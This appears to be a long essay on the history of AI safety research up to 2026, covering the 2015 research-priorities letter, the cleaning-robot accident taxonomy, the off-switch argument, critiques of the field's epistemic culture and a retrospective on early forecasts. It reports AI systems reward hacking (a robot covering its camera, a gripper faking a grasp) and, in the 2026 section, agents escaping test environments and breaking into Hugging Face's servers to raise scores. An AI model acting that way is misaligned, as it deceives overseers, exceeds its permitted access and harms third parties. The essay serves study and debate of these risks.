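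The organisers showed the participants an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, and published it on 12 January. The signatories observed that AI research had mostly produced techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose". They recommended more work on making AI robust and beneficial, and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter referred only to "potential pitfalls" and did not mention extinction or superintelligence.

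More than 150 people signed the letter at first, including Russell, Bostrom, Musk, Hawking and the founders of DeepMind. Oren Etzioni, who thought the press was maligning his field, also signed. Twenty months later, he published his article denying that experts saw a threat. Tegmark had reportedly circulated the letter to find common ground between people like Etzioni and people who feared for humanity's survival. He succeeded, but since both sides could agree to the text, the signatures weren't evidence for either side's view.

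Fifteen years after Yudkowsky founded his institute, some of its supporters were afraid of embarrassing their own cause. In a LessWrong discussion headed *Research priorities for artificial intelligence*, one reader was impressed that Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had all signed. Another wondered whether the forum's members should sign too, or whether "serious people" would then see "a giant LW puppy jumping up and down while barking loudly".

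The letter came with *Research Priorities*, a twelve-page list of research topics by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. The list began with short-term questions, starting with how to get the most economic benefit from AI. Many people commented on it, including Horvitz, Muehlhauser, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and Ryan Calo, who would soon argue in *Nature* that fear of superintelligence was a distraction.

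Russell and his co-authors connected short-term and long-term problems by grouping both under the same four headings: verification, validity, security and control. For a self-driving car, verification means checking that the software meets its specification, and validity means checking that the specification is what passengers want. Security means making sure nobody can hack into the brakes, and control means making sure a person can take over if the system turns out to be wrong. The same checks make sense for a superintelligent machine, although control is much harder if the machine resists. Researchers working on cars could therefore share a research programme with Russell, who worried about superintelligence.

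Musk's $10 million paid for a first round of research under this programme. At the end of the year, Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015) reprinted the letter in AAAI's *AI Magazine* as *Letter to the Editor*. The ten authors included three founders of DeepMind, as well as Horvitz and Selman, who had reported their panel's "overall skepticism" six years earlier. None of the ten was from MIRI or FHI.

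Even so, many researchers objected to any talk of the long term. In the summer of 2016, the White House held four symposia on AI. In *Transcript*, Conn (2016) said while introducing a Future of Life Institute podcast that she had watched all four and noticed how often researchers insisted that talks should deal only with short-term issues.

### Five ways for a cleaning robot to go wrong

Conn's guests included Dario Amodei, who had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Its six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt had argued with Yudkowsky about MIRI's strategy in 2013, and Paul Christiano had produced some of the best results of MIRI's workshops. Another author, Chris Olah, announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016). He called most earlier discussion of the subject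 "very hypothetical and speculative" and thought it essential to base the concerns on real machine learning.

The paper describes five kinds of accident and illustrates each with a robot that cleans offices.

| Problem | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because going round it would take longer |
| Reward hacking | It covers its own camera so that it sees no mess |
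| Scalable oversight | Nobody has time to check everything it throws away, so a phone goes out with the sweet wrappers |
| Safe exploration | It experiments with faster ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | It learned to clean in an office and uses the same methods in a factory, where they are dangerous |

In the first two cases, the designers gave the robot the wrong objective. In the third, they know what they want, but it is impractical to check often enough whether the robot is doing it. In the last two, the objective may be good, and the harm comes from how the robot learns or from gaps in its training.

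A robot that earns one point for every minute in which it sees no mess might prefer covering its camera to cleaning. If the room takes twenty minutes to clean, the robot earns 40 points in an hour by cleaning it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests that the robot might instead knock a towel onto its own head, which would earn it 59 points if it took a minute.

A designer can subtract points when a robot breaks a vase, but nobody could list everything in an office that the robot might damage. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), researchers later built a set of small simulated worlds, the AI Safety Gridworlds, to test this sort of problem. In one of them, a program has to get from one place to another without changing its surroundings in a way it can't undo. The program clearly succeeds or fails, so people who disagree about superintelligence can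 still agree about which method works better.

In August 2016 Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, with colleagues there and at other universities, including Selman at Cornell. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year, nearly as much as MIRI had raised in 2014.

The centre's researchers soon offered a new answer to a problem that had troubled MIRI, how to build a machine that lets people switch it off. They suggested making the machine unsure of what people want. Suppose it is considering an action that has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth minus 10. The expected value is 2 if it acts at once and 0 if it switches itself off. But if it waits for an owner who knows whether the action is good and will switch it off if the action is bad, the expected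 value is 6. The machine has a reason to leave the switch alone because the owner's decision gives it information about whether the action is good.

This reason disappears if the machine becomes certain that its action is good, and it weakens if the owner makes mistakes. If the owner presses the switch at random, waiting is worth only 1, and the machine does better to act. The result therefore doesn't guarantee that a superintelligence would defer to us if it thought it knew better. But it is a clear claim with stated conditions, and in 2017 the researchers presented it at the same conference series where Russell had sat on his panel four years earlier.

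These efforts gave AI safety a modest place in academia. Krueger recalls that the first AI safety workshop at a leading machine learning conference took place in 2016. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) still calls the field "nascent" and says it had no conference of its own, but that AI safety workshops and panels had become a regular part of the big AI conferences. Researchers who accepted the subject were not always interested in it. When Krueger told people at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and tell him about their work on computer vision.

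### What the respectable version left out

Krueger doubted the strategy from the start. In a 2015 email to his research group, reprinted in *Diary of a Doomer*, he wrote that the priorities document failed to convey a proper sense of urgency. He thought this was "probably a deliberate move to gain wider support". He also thought the document showed that researchers understood almost nothing about the risks, so it should have called for a radical refocusing of research, not just more of it.

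Krueger was probably right about the motive, given what Tegmark was reportedly trying to do. But anyone who kept reading the document would have found the danger described. Krueger himself quoted a passage from the long-term part, which explains that a system trying to complete a task has a natural reason to avoid being switched off or altered. This was Omohundro's argument, now in a document that AAAI's former president had commented on. Russell had also given his opinion in a national newspaper eight months earlier. In the same email, Krueger wrote that the study of these risks was quickly becoming a reputable scientific field, which was what the document was meant to achieve.

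Olah and his colleagues had a different reason for leaving superintelligence in the background. They thought testable problems made for better science, whatever anyone believed about the far future. A researcher can test a method for stopping robots from breaking vases and find that it fails, but MIRI had no comparable way to check its picture of a superintelligent agent. Amodei and Steinhardt's preference for testable problems was sincere, since they had been pressing MIRI in 2013 to explain itself in terms that other researchers could use.

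The two sides differed over whether solutions for weak machines would carry over to strong ones. A penalty for irreversible changes may work in a small simulated world because its designers know every change that is possible there. In the real world, a very capable machine might find a change they had not thought of. None of the five problems was directly about Bostrom's treacherous turn. Muehlhauser's warning about mathematicians also applied to machine learning. A student could spend years working on distributional shift by helping image recognition programs cope with unfamiliar photographs, and do nothing about the danger that had led to the list.

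Nobody could have settled this in 2016, but Krueger's complaint applies more strongly to the letter than to the paper. Agreeing with the letter meant accepting a sentence hardly anybody could reject, while the paper gave people questions to investigate. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits *Concrete Problems* with turning the philosophical concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical agenda. It also describes AI safety and AI ethics research as separate silos, so the common ground of 2015 did not last.

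### A community that judged its own work

While some people in AI safety sought places in universities, the field was also building its own institutions. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska et al., 2024) studies these institutions by examining the field's "epistemic culture", meaning the values and habits through which a group decides what counts as knowledge. It covers four parts of this culture: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

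They mainly found that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforced each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. She then realises that the people who shaped her career are also shaping what companies, journalists and governments think about AI. Large sums made this easier in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund paid for many such projects before his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt.

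Much of this began on a smaller scale in the early period, with SIAI's prize and its recruiting through LessWrong. Academics in most fields also recruit students through clubs, give prizes and hire their friends, and a belief spread this way can still be true. The criticism matters most for forecasts, because if the same people predict when AGI will arrive, judge one another's predictions and decide who gets funding based on them, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

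Ahmed's study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* openly critical of the AI industry. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), a podcast about the issue, quotes its editors as arguing that the power and wealth of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. If that is true, winning acceptance from computer science was weaker evidence of quality than the early researchers had hoped. Ahmed has continued her research by interviewing people who work on alignment, and the Science & Justice Research Center (2025) at Santa Cruz announced a talk on her preliminary findings.

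Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar criticism from closer to the field. Transformer is an AI news site whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much AI safety research. Many safety researchers now publish on preprint servers or LessWrong instead of in journals. Natural language processing researchers complain that newcomers studying the inner workings of AI models rediscover existing methods. Other critics compare research on scheming by AI systems to the ape language research of fifty years ago, in which scientists hoping to find language in apes saw more of it than was there.

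The field has some good replies. Even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, and by then the model it describes may be out of date. Peer review in computer science is often poor, and some reviewers have ChatGPT do it for them. Safety researchers also worked almost alone for close to a decade, so it isn't surprising that they know one another. They may also disagree more than outsiders suppose. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) reported on interviews with 17 safety experts and found more opposition to the field's standard views than expected.

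Other replies are less convincing. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, which is more or less what the critics were complaining about. Others said they did not know how to write a machine learning paper, but they could learn that with a few years of practice.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that the field needs stricter rules than ordinary AI research. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, he reasons, while safety researchers have to show that it will not do something, even when somebody tries to make it. Safety researchers therefore need to know about the one test in 1,000 that a system fails, even though its overall score is excellent. Navaie's eight principles include publishing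 plans and data in advance, reporting failures, separating speculation from established fact, and commissioning at least one independent and hostile attempt to replicate any major safety claim.

Navaie examined ten alignment papers to see how far current practice falls short. Nine discussed their own limitations seriously, and four reported worst cases or deliberate attacks. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its main claim. The sample was very small, and Navaie did all the scoring himself. But if a quarter of all alignment papers had such a check, a random sample of ten would include none of those papers only about 6 per cent of the time. He is now working on a larger study with a second scorer.

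A group that followed Navaie's rules alone would publish later than its rivals, because it would have to wait for a hostile replication. Someone who expects AGI within two years may also think there is no time to wait. Navaie therefore sees this as a coordination problem, which journals, funders and laboratories could help solve by asking everyone to follow the rules.

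## Which early judgements have held up by 2026?

Early AI safety researchers had few outsiders to check their work, but by late 2026 anyone can compare their main claims with existing AI systems.

| Claim | Who made it, and when | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will become very powerful within decades | Vinge, 1993; the experts in FHI's survey, 2012–13 | Borne out, though superintelligence has not arrived |
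| It will come as agents that pursue goals, not only as tools | SIAI's supporters, by 2012 | Borne out, because people chose to build agents |
| It will act against instructions in pursuit of a task | Omohundro, 2008 | Borne out on a small scale |
| Designers will write its values in by hand | Assumed in much of the work up to 2014 | Wrong |
| One small project may suddenly leap ahead | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Wrong about the small project, undecided about the leap |
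| Theory worked out in advance will fit the systems people build | Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | Mostly wrong |

### Powerful AI within decades

Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and it had not arrived when that period ended in 2023, although he also said he would be surprised if it came after 2030. FHI's experts gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and MIRI's 2014 profile put smarter-than-human AI in the second half of the century "if not sooner". If anything, these later forecasts now look cautious.

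OhmyNews' *"AI 인류 장악 확률 33%"... 이조차 낙관적이라는 연구원의 증언*, a South Korean report on a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, gives two measures of progress. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated in 2025 that the length of task an AI system could complete alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, tasks become about 1,200 times as long in six years. Anthropic, measuring its own product, says that AI led less than 1 per cent of its AI research in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August.

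Researchers' expectations have also changed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll by the news site Cybernews of 103 people who had published on AI. About 22 per cent thought AGI already existed and another 44 per cent expected it within five years, but just over half said that reaching it would take a fundamental discovery. Only 13 per cent put superintelligence more than 25 years away. In Oren Etzioni's 2016 poll of AAAI fellows, more than nine in ten said it was more than 25 years away or would never arrive. The two polls covered different kinds of researcher, and the Cybernews sample was small, but the gap is very wide.

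The early researchers were right that the subject could not wait for another century, and Rodney Brooks, who saw nothing to worry about for a few hundred years, looks wrong. But they had not foreseen that progress would come through neural networks. In 2013 Yudkowsky still thought neural networks had "lost". A year earlier, David Krueger had watched Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures, which included a network that wrote rambling text one character at a time. In *Diary of a Doomer*, he describes cutting his own estimate from about a century to a couple of decades.

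### Agents that act against instructions

Karnofsky had expected that programmers could build AI as a tool rather than an agent, and for a while they more or less did. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it answered questions and left people to act on the answers. Companies then used the same kind of model to build agents that write and run programs, browse the web and carry out long tasks. *Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that people will make AI into an agent before it becomes one by accident, and that somebody will just tell a model to improve itself, with no need for a complicated story about instrumental convergence.

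The early researchers were right that AI agents would be built, mainly because people wanted them, which was the least philosophical of the researchers' reasons for expecting them. Nobody has yet tested the stronger claim that even a very capable machine built only to answer questions would be dangerous.

By the end of September 2026, according to OhmyNews, AI companies had disclosed 13 cases in which their systems got out of closed test environments, and in July OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents did this without being asked, while trying to raise their scores on a task. Omohundro predicted something close to this in 2008, when he argued that a system will take a harmful step no one programmed if the step serves its goal. Yann LeCun attributes such incidents to bad engineering. He may be right, but Omohundro was describing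 what a capable system does when its engineers have made a mistake. The incidents give much less support to the idea that a machine would scheme for years to protect itself or take over the world.

They also support Ben Garfinkel, an FHI researcher and one of the early field's friendlier critics. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he doubted that a treacherous turn would come without warning. If AI improved gradually, he argued, people would see clumsy or failed deceptions long before any system could do catastrophic harm. He compared this to children, who lie constantly although they are bad at it and often get caught. He already had a small example, a robotic gripper that had learned to look as if it was holding an object when it wasn't. The failures of 2026 were likewise visible and fell far short of catastrophe,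 which is reassuring only if people fix the cause as well as the cases they catch.

### Values that nobody wrote down

Much early work pictured a designer giving the machine a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome. Yudkowsky and Bostrom did not think anyone could simply list human values. Coherent extrapolated volition, for example, would have had the machine work them out. But someone would still have had to define that procedure exactly, and one wrong definition might be fatal. *Superintelligence* has a chapter on giving machines goals, which Garfinkel recalled has only about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning, a main method of building advanced systems by 2020.

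Developers of today's leading systems choose the training data and what to reward instead of writing such a formula. An automatic process then adjusts an enormous number of internal settings. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion. Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that these systems are "grown—not built", and that developers can instil values in them only approximately.

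Garfinkel pointed out that people can train a machine to recognise faces or fly a helicopter without being able to specify how to do it, so he saw no reason why a machine could not learn human preferences the same way. He and Jacob Steinhardt, who told Yudkowsky something similar in 2013, have turned out to be right about this. A modern chatbot can explain why covering the universe with smiling faces would not make anybody happy.

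Yudkowsky replied to Steinhardt that the machine would understand this and not care, and the success of chatbots does not refute that. Training rewards behaviour, and a system may behave well in training because it has the intended goal or because it has another goal that produces the same behaviour there. By 2020, MIRI researchers were studying a version of this problem called "mesa-optimisation". The difficulty has moved from writing the right goal to finding out which goal a system has learned. Krueger says that present tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

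### The small project that leaps ahead

Garfinkel borrowed Yudkowsky's phrase "brain in a box" for a scenario he found implicit in most early writing. In this scenario, AI hardly changes the world for years. Then, within perhaps a month or even a day, somebody has a machine about as capable as a person at everything, and it soon becomes far more capable. He noticed that early researchers had argued at length about the jump from human level to superintelligence, but had mostly taken the sudden arrival at human level for granted.

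That arrival has been gradual. Language models improved year after year in public, and millions of people were using them while they were still much better than a person at some tasks and much worse at others. In the 2008 debate, Robin Hanson expected progress to come from more computing power and many small improvements. Garfinkel thought in 2020 that this prediction had held up well, and it looks even better now. A small project also has little chance of competing. OhmyNews cites a draft share prospectus in which Anthropic reported a loss of $8.06 billion for 2025, about 6,500 times what MIRI raised in 2014. The 13 escapes involved systems from four companies (five from OpenAI, four from Anthropic, three from Google and one from Meta), so no single developer has such systems to itself.

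The critics also made mistakes. Eric Drexler, Garfinkel's colleague at FHI, argued that specialised systems might do most of the important work, partly because it was easier to build several programs that each played one Atari game than one program that played them all. Companies have since put most of their effort into general models that can translate, write software and discuss law.

The second jump is still possible. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told the New York hearing that automated AI research was months away, "not decades or even 5 years". In the Cybernews poll, 26 per cent of researchers thought AI could already improve itself with little human help, and only 3 per cent thought it never would. If machines do most AI research, people will be able to observe how fast AI improves itself, which Hanson and Yudkowsky could only argue about in 2008.

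### Theory and the machines people built

The mathematics that Soares and Fallenstein proposed in 2014 has so far had little to do with how companies build or train AI. Companies replace language models without having them prove theorems about their successors, so the Löbian obstacle has not been a practical barrier.

Researchers still work on some of the early problems, though not with the early mathematics. One is corrigibility, which is whether a system lets people correct it or switch it off. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 list of research priorities called work on it "tractable and useful". Krueger noticed at the time that the MIRI paper the list cited had left even the simple version of the problem "wide-open". Researchers now have real agents on which to test a question that the early theory raised but did not answer.

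MIRI would say that the theory was never tried properly, because most of the field works on problems "orthogonal to the core difficulties". That could be true of future machines, but the 2014 expectation that the theory would be ready when engineers needed it has still not held up.

### How little the arguments had been checked

Garfinkel's main complaint was that people had relied too heavily on a few texts. By 2020 donors had given millions and many people, Garfinkel among them, had changed careers because of arguments set out at length only in *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays. After going through the arguments step by step, he thought an existential accident was about a tenth as likely as he had before. He compared himself to a reader who finds a dubious assumption and some missing steps in a mathematical proof, and concludes that the theorem may still be true but hasn't been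 proved.

One argument he criticised was that most possible goals would lead a powerful machine to do harm, so the machines people build will probably be harmful. An aeroplane with a hundred windows has about 10^30 possible combinations of open and closed windows, and only one has them all closed. Nobody concludes that aircraft will fly with their windows open, because engineers do not choose at random. This is a good objection to counting goals. It is weaker when people cannot see what they have chosen, and a goal inside a neural network is much harder to see than an open window.

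Garfinkel also asked why so few people had noticed the gaps. Most critics dismissed the book without engaging with it, so they were easy to ignore. Hanson and Katja Grace had published serious objections, but few people read them. Readers inside the movement tended to assume that someone smarter had already dealt with their doubts, perhaps in a private document. Each took the others' acceptance as evidence that the arguments had been checked.

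Some people questioned this history in the discussion below Garfinkel's *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. Wei Dai replied that he and others on LessWrong had pointed out many of the problems years earlier. Another participant doubted that many individuals had changed their minds, and thought that newcomers with different views had joined. But the same person remembered people in 2016 carefully interpreting brief, cryptic remarks they had heard third-hand from some supposed authority.

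The arguments had changed as deep learning advanced. Researchers talked less about a machine rewriting its own code and more about what happens as ordinary training gets more computing power. Paul Christiano described a gradual failure, which Hanson compared to dealing with a mechanic who recommends unnecessary repairs. The customer cannot judge the work, and the mechanic's interests differ from his. With advanced AI, the mechanic would be far cleverer than any customer. Hanson objected that economists had not found cleverer mechanics to be worse for their customers. The exchange ended after a few blog posts, which was the kind of thing Garfinkel was complaining about.

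He believed many people had also come to expect AGI later than they had in 2017, but he admitted that the newer views might be wrong. That concession looks wise after ChatGPT. He never thought the field had too much money. He pointed out that it had received less in its whole history than the makers of the 2017 film *The Boss Baby* had spent on producing and marketing it, and he said society should spend at least five times as much as the film cost.

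### The scientists who changed their minds

Yoshua Bengio once blamed alarm about AI on science fiction, but a November 2026 CBS News story is headlined *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Geoffrey Hinton had also played down the danger, but by December 2024 he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent.

The most important public sign of the change was the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing that risk "should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger, who says he initiated it, also says that for most of his career the subject was taboo and that researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. Hinton, Bengio, hundreds of other researchers and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement.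 Signing did not commit anybody to a probability, but nobody could sign while thinking extinction an absurd thing to worry about, so these signatures are stronger evidence of the change than those on the 2015 letter.

The warnings became much more urgent in autumn 2026. When Coxon left Anthropic, he wrote in a post that AI's developers sincerely think it might kill everybody by the end of the decade (reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse*, 2026). Other researchers backed him. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term. The Pentagon rejected the warning, according to Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026).

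In November Hinton told an audience that he found Christiano's talks terrifying and would pass their message on to government leaders. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports Christiano as saying that an AI takeover would be roughly a coin toss if companies built as fast as they could. In September Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15 per cent over three years. These are personal estimates, and the higher one applies only if nobody intervenes. Hinton was also repeating Christiano, who had taken part in MIRI's early workshops, so their views should not count as independent evidence on this point.

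About 400 scientists from 34 countries, again including Hinton and Bengio, signed an open letter that autumn calling for an international body to set containment standards for advanced AI and keep a register of serious incidents. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, refused to sign, saying that the recent incidents came from engineering failures and did not show an existential risk, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight*. TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* lists the letter's other demands, which include initially isolating the most advanced models from outside networks. Someone who agreed with LeCun about extinction could have supported all of these measures as good engineering, without sharing the stronger beliefs of the letter's most famous signatories.

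Rank-and-file researchers are divided. In the Cybernews poll, nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 29 per cent expected it to be bad. Almost two thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk within five years, and nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow down the most advanced work. But most saw the main dangers in how people would use AI and in its effects on society. Researchers as a group have come to take the early worry seriously without adopting MIRI's view that disaster is the likely result.

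Some sceptics have also reconsidered their reasoning. Just after OpenAI created the language model GPT-2, Nicholas Carlini went to a dinner there as Google's representative to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 harmed nobody. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini writes that he was right "for the wrong reasons", because the model was too incompetent to do harm and the people who worried about its successors had the better argument.

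### Did the people who feared AI speed it up?

The most serious criticism of the early field is that it helped to create the companies now building the kind of AI it feared. Shane Legg had won SIAI's prize before he co-founded DeepMind, and two of SIAI's main donors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, were among DeepMind's first investors. Musk helped to found and fund OpenAI in the same year that he paid for the first large round of safety grants. Dario Amodei, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2013, left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had in his opinion done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, partly by helping DeepMind to get funded and by influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had some interest in portraying a fierce critic as a contributor to AGI, but the other links don't depend on his account.

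Safety research contributed, as did safety money. Christiano developed the method for training chatbots on human feedback, as La Nouvelle Tribune mentions. It was a way to make a system do what people want, and it also made language models pleasant enough to sell.

The warning gave ambitious readers a reason to build superintelligence themselves. If the first superintelligence will decide the future, and most people would build it carelessly, then somebody careful should build it first. Tallinn had used a similar argument when he defended Friendly AI research to Karnofsky. Several companies can follow this reasoning at once, which leads to a race. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York hearing that companies were "racing towards superintelligence".

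Defenders make a strong case that companies would have pursued powerful AI anyway. Hinton's group in Toronto made the breakthrough in image recognition in 2012 without any help from people worried about extinction. Google soon hired Hinton, and Facebook hired LeCun. Once neural networks worked, large companies had strong commercial reasons to enlarge them. On this account, the early field may have changed who leads the race and brought powerful AI forward by a few years, but did not cause it. That is plausible, though few investors in 2010 would openly fund AGI, and it isn't obvious who would have replaced them.

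They also say that worried people do more good inside the leading companies than outside, because they can study the most capable systems and argue for restraint. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to control its pace, and Altman agreed. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) also describes company leaders asking for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. But OhmyNews points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new products about ten days after those statements. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down but not do so alone because it fears losing its place to a less careful rival.

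The links between the early field and the companies are well documented, but nobody can measure how much time safety researchers lost because of them. If Yudkowsky was right that much of the theory has to be worked out in sequence, losing even a few years could matter. The loss would be smaller if researchers learned more from the real systems that arrived sooner than they would have from the extra time.

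### MIRI gives up on solving the problem in time

MIRI judged its own work more harshly than most of its critics did. In 2017 it moved from the mathematics of idealised agents to research that involved more engineering, and at the end of 2020 Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed". MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* that the whole field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. A poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023 found a median forecast of nine years until AGI.

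Politics began to seem slightly more promising as hope in research fell. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs was the magazine's most-read page for a week. When Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, the majority leader opened it by asking everybody for their probability of doom. MIRI therefore put policy and communications ahead of research. It wanted governments to agree to stop work on smarter-than-human AI or, failing that, to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later. Bourgon thought these efforts were very unlikely to save anyone, but more likely to work than anything else he knew of.

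Lisa Thiergart, a colleague whose dissent MIRI published in a footnote, thought MIRI was still best at research. She expected solid technical evidence, aimed at government advisers and AI companies, to achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. One reader objected that only ten or twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, and their failure did not mean physics was stuck. On that view, MIRI had good evidence against its own approach and much less against approaches nobody had tried.

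In 2012 Karnofsky predicted that MIRI's theory would probably have no effect. By December 2024 MIRI largely agreed with him about the theory, and concluded that this made the danger greater. MIRI (2024) said an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended the most advanced AI research.

Yudkowsky and Soares took the argument to general readers in September 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A year later, in the poll the Los Angeles Times reported, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it very important for the government to keep it under human control. The poll cannot show how much MIRI contributed to these opinions, because it came after months of news about escaped agents. President Trump still opposed slowing down because he feared China would gain the advantage.

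## When is it reasonable to persist with research that experts reject?

If most experts reject an idea, an outsider has good reason to doubt it, but the strength of that reason depends on how the experts came to their view. David Krueger had three guesses about why AI researchers were so calm in 2013: they had good arguments, they welcomed replacement by machines, or they had hardly thought about the danger.

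If the experts have good arguments, the outsider should probably give up. But some experts agree that AI may replace humanity and would welcome it, and their technical knowledge gives them no special authority on whether that would be bad. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) gives the example of Hugo de Garis, who argued that humanity should make room for superintelligent beings. If the experts have not thought about the question, their lack of concern is very weak evidence that the danger is small. Krueger thought this was mostly the case, and Karnofsky formed a similar impression, though each was judging from the people he happened to meet.

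### What silence is worth

Suppose you give an odd idea a 20 per cent chance of being right, and there are ten experts who could judge it. An expert who examines the idea has a 60 per cent chance of agreeing with it if it is right and a 10 per cent chance if it is wrong. You then learn that none of the ten has spoken in favour of it. This is how likely you should now think the idea is:

| Experts who examined the idea | If everyone who agrees says so | If half of those who agree keep quiet |
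|---|---|---|
| All ten | Under 0.01 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Two | 5 per cent | 12 per cent |
| None | 20 per cent | 20 per cent |

Suppose two experts would each speak up if they thought the idea was right. The chance that both stay silent is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, if the idea is right, and 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, if it is wrong. Silence is about five times as likely if the idea is wrong, so your estimate that it is right falls from 20 per cent to about 5. If all ten experts have looked at the idea, their silence nearly refutes it. This calculation assumes that they judge independently, but ten colleagues who trained together and read the same papers may be equivalent to only two or three independent judges.

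No figure in the table is above 20 per cent. Learning that experts never examined an idea removes an objection to it, but doesn't make the idea more likely to be true than it was before you considered the experts' opinion. The early AI safety researchers still needed their own arguments to justify the 20 per cent figure.

Experts who study an idea and reject it provide much stronger evidence against it than experts who say nothing. The AAAI panel of 2009 at least discussed the intelligence explosion, but its report gave no reasons for the panel's skepticism, so an outsider could not tell how carefully the scientists had examined the argument.

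### What experts knew in 2025

By 2025 the danger was widely known, but many AI researchers still did not know the main arguments for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that was emailed to 1,090 people and received 111 replies. Most of the people on the list had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The rest included about a hundred PhD students, about twenty LinkedIn contacts and members of a Cambridge AI safety fellowship. The fellowship's members made up most of the safety researchers in the sample, and the fellowship also paid for the survey.

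In Field's survey, 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, although it is one of the central ideas behind concern about AI risk. People who knew the safety terms tended to be more concerned. For example, 15 per cent of those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising very capable systems, agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

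Another explanation is that people who are already worried read more about the subject. Most people who can explain what Saturn in the seventh house means believe in astrology, but that doesn't show that studying astrology reveals its truth.

The safety researchers in Field's sample, though there were only about ten of them, could account for the weak correlation (−0.23) across the whole sample between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement with that statement was 1.57, while the academics' was 3.27. If the safety researchers averaged 3.5 out of 4 for knowing the term and everybody else averaged about 1, the gap between the two groups would produce a correlation of roughly that size, even if knowing the term made no difference to anyone's opinion.

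Field also tested more directly whether learning about the arguments changes opinions. Respondents rated nine statements, read one of four passages, and rated the statements again. One passage was by Stuart Russell, two were other well-known warnings about technology, and the fourth was a *Wired* article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the passages had similar effects. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, and months of study might change opinions more than a few minutes' reading. Still, the experiment gives little support to the hope that experts would agree if they read the arguments.

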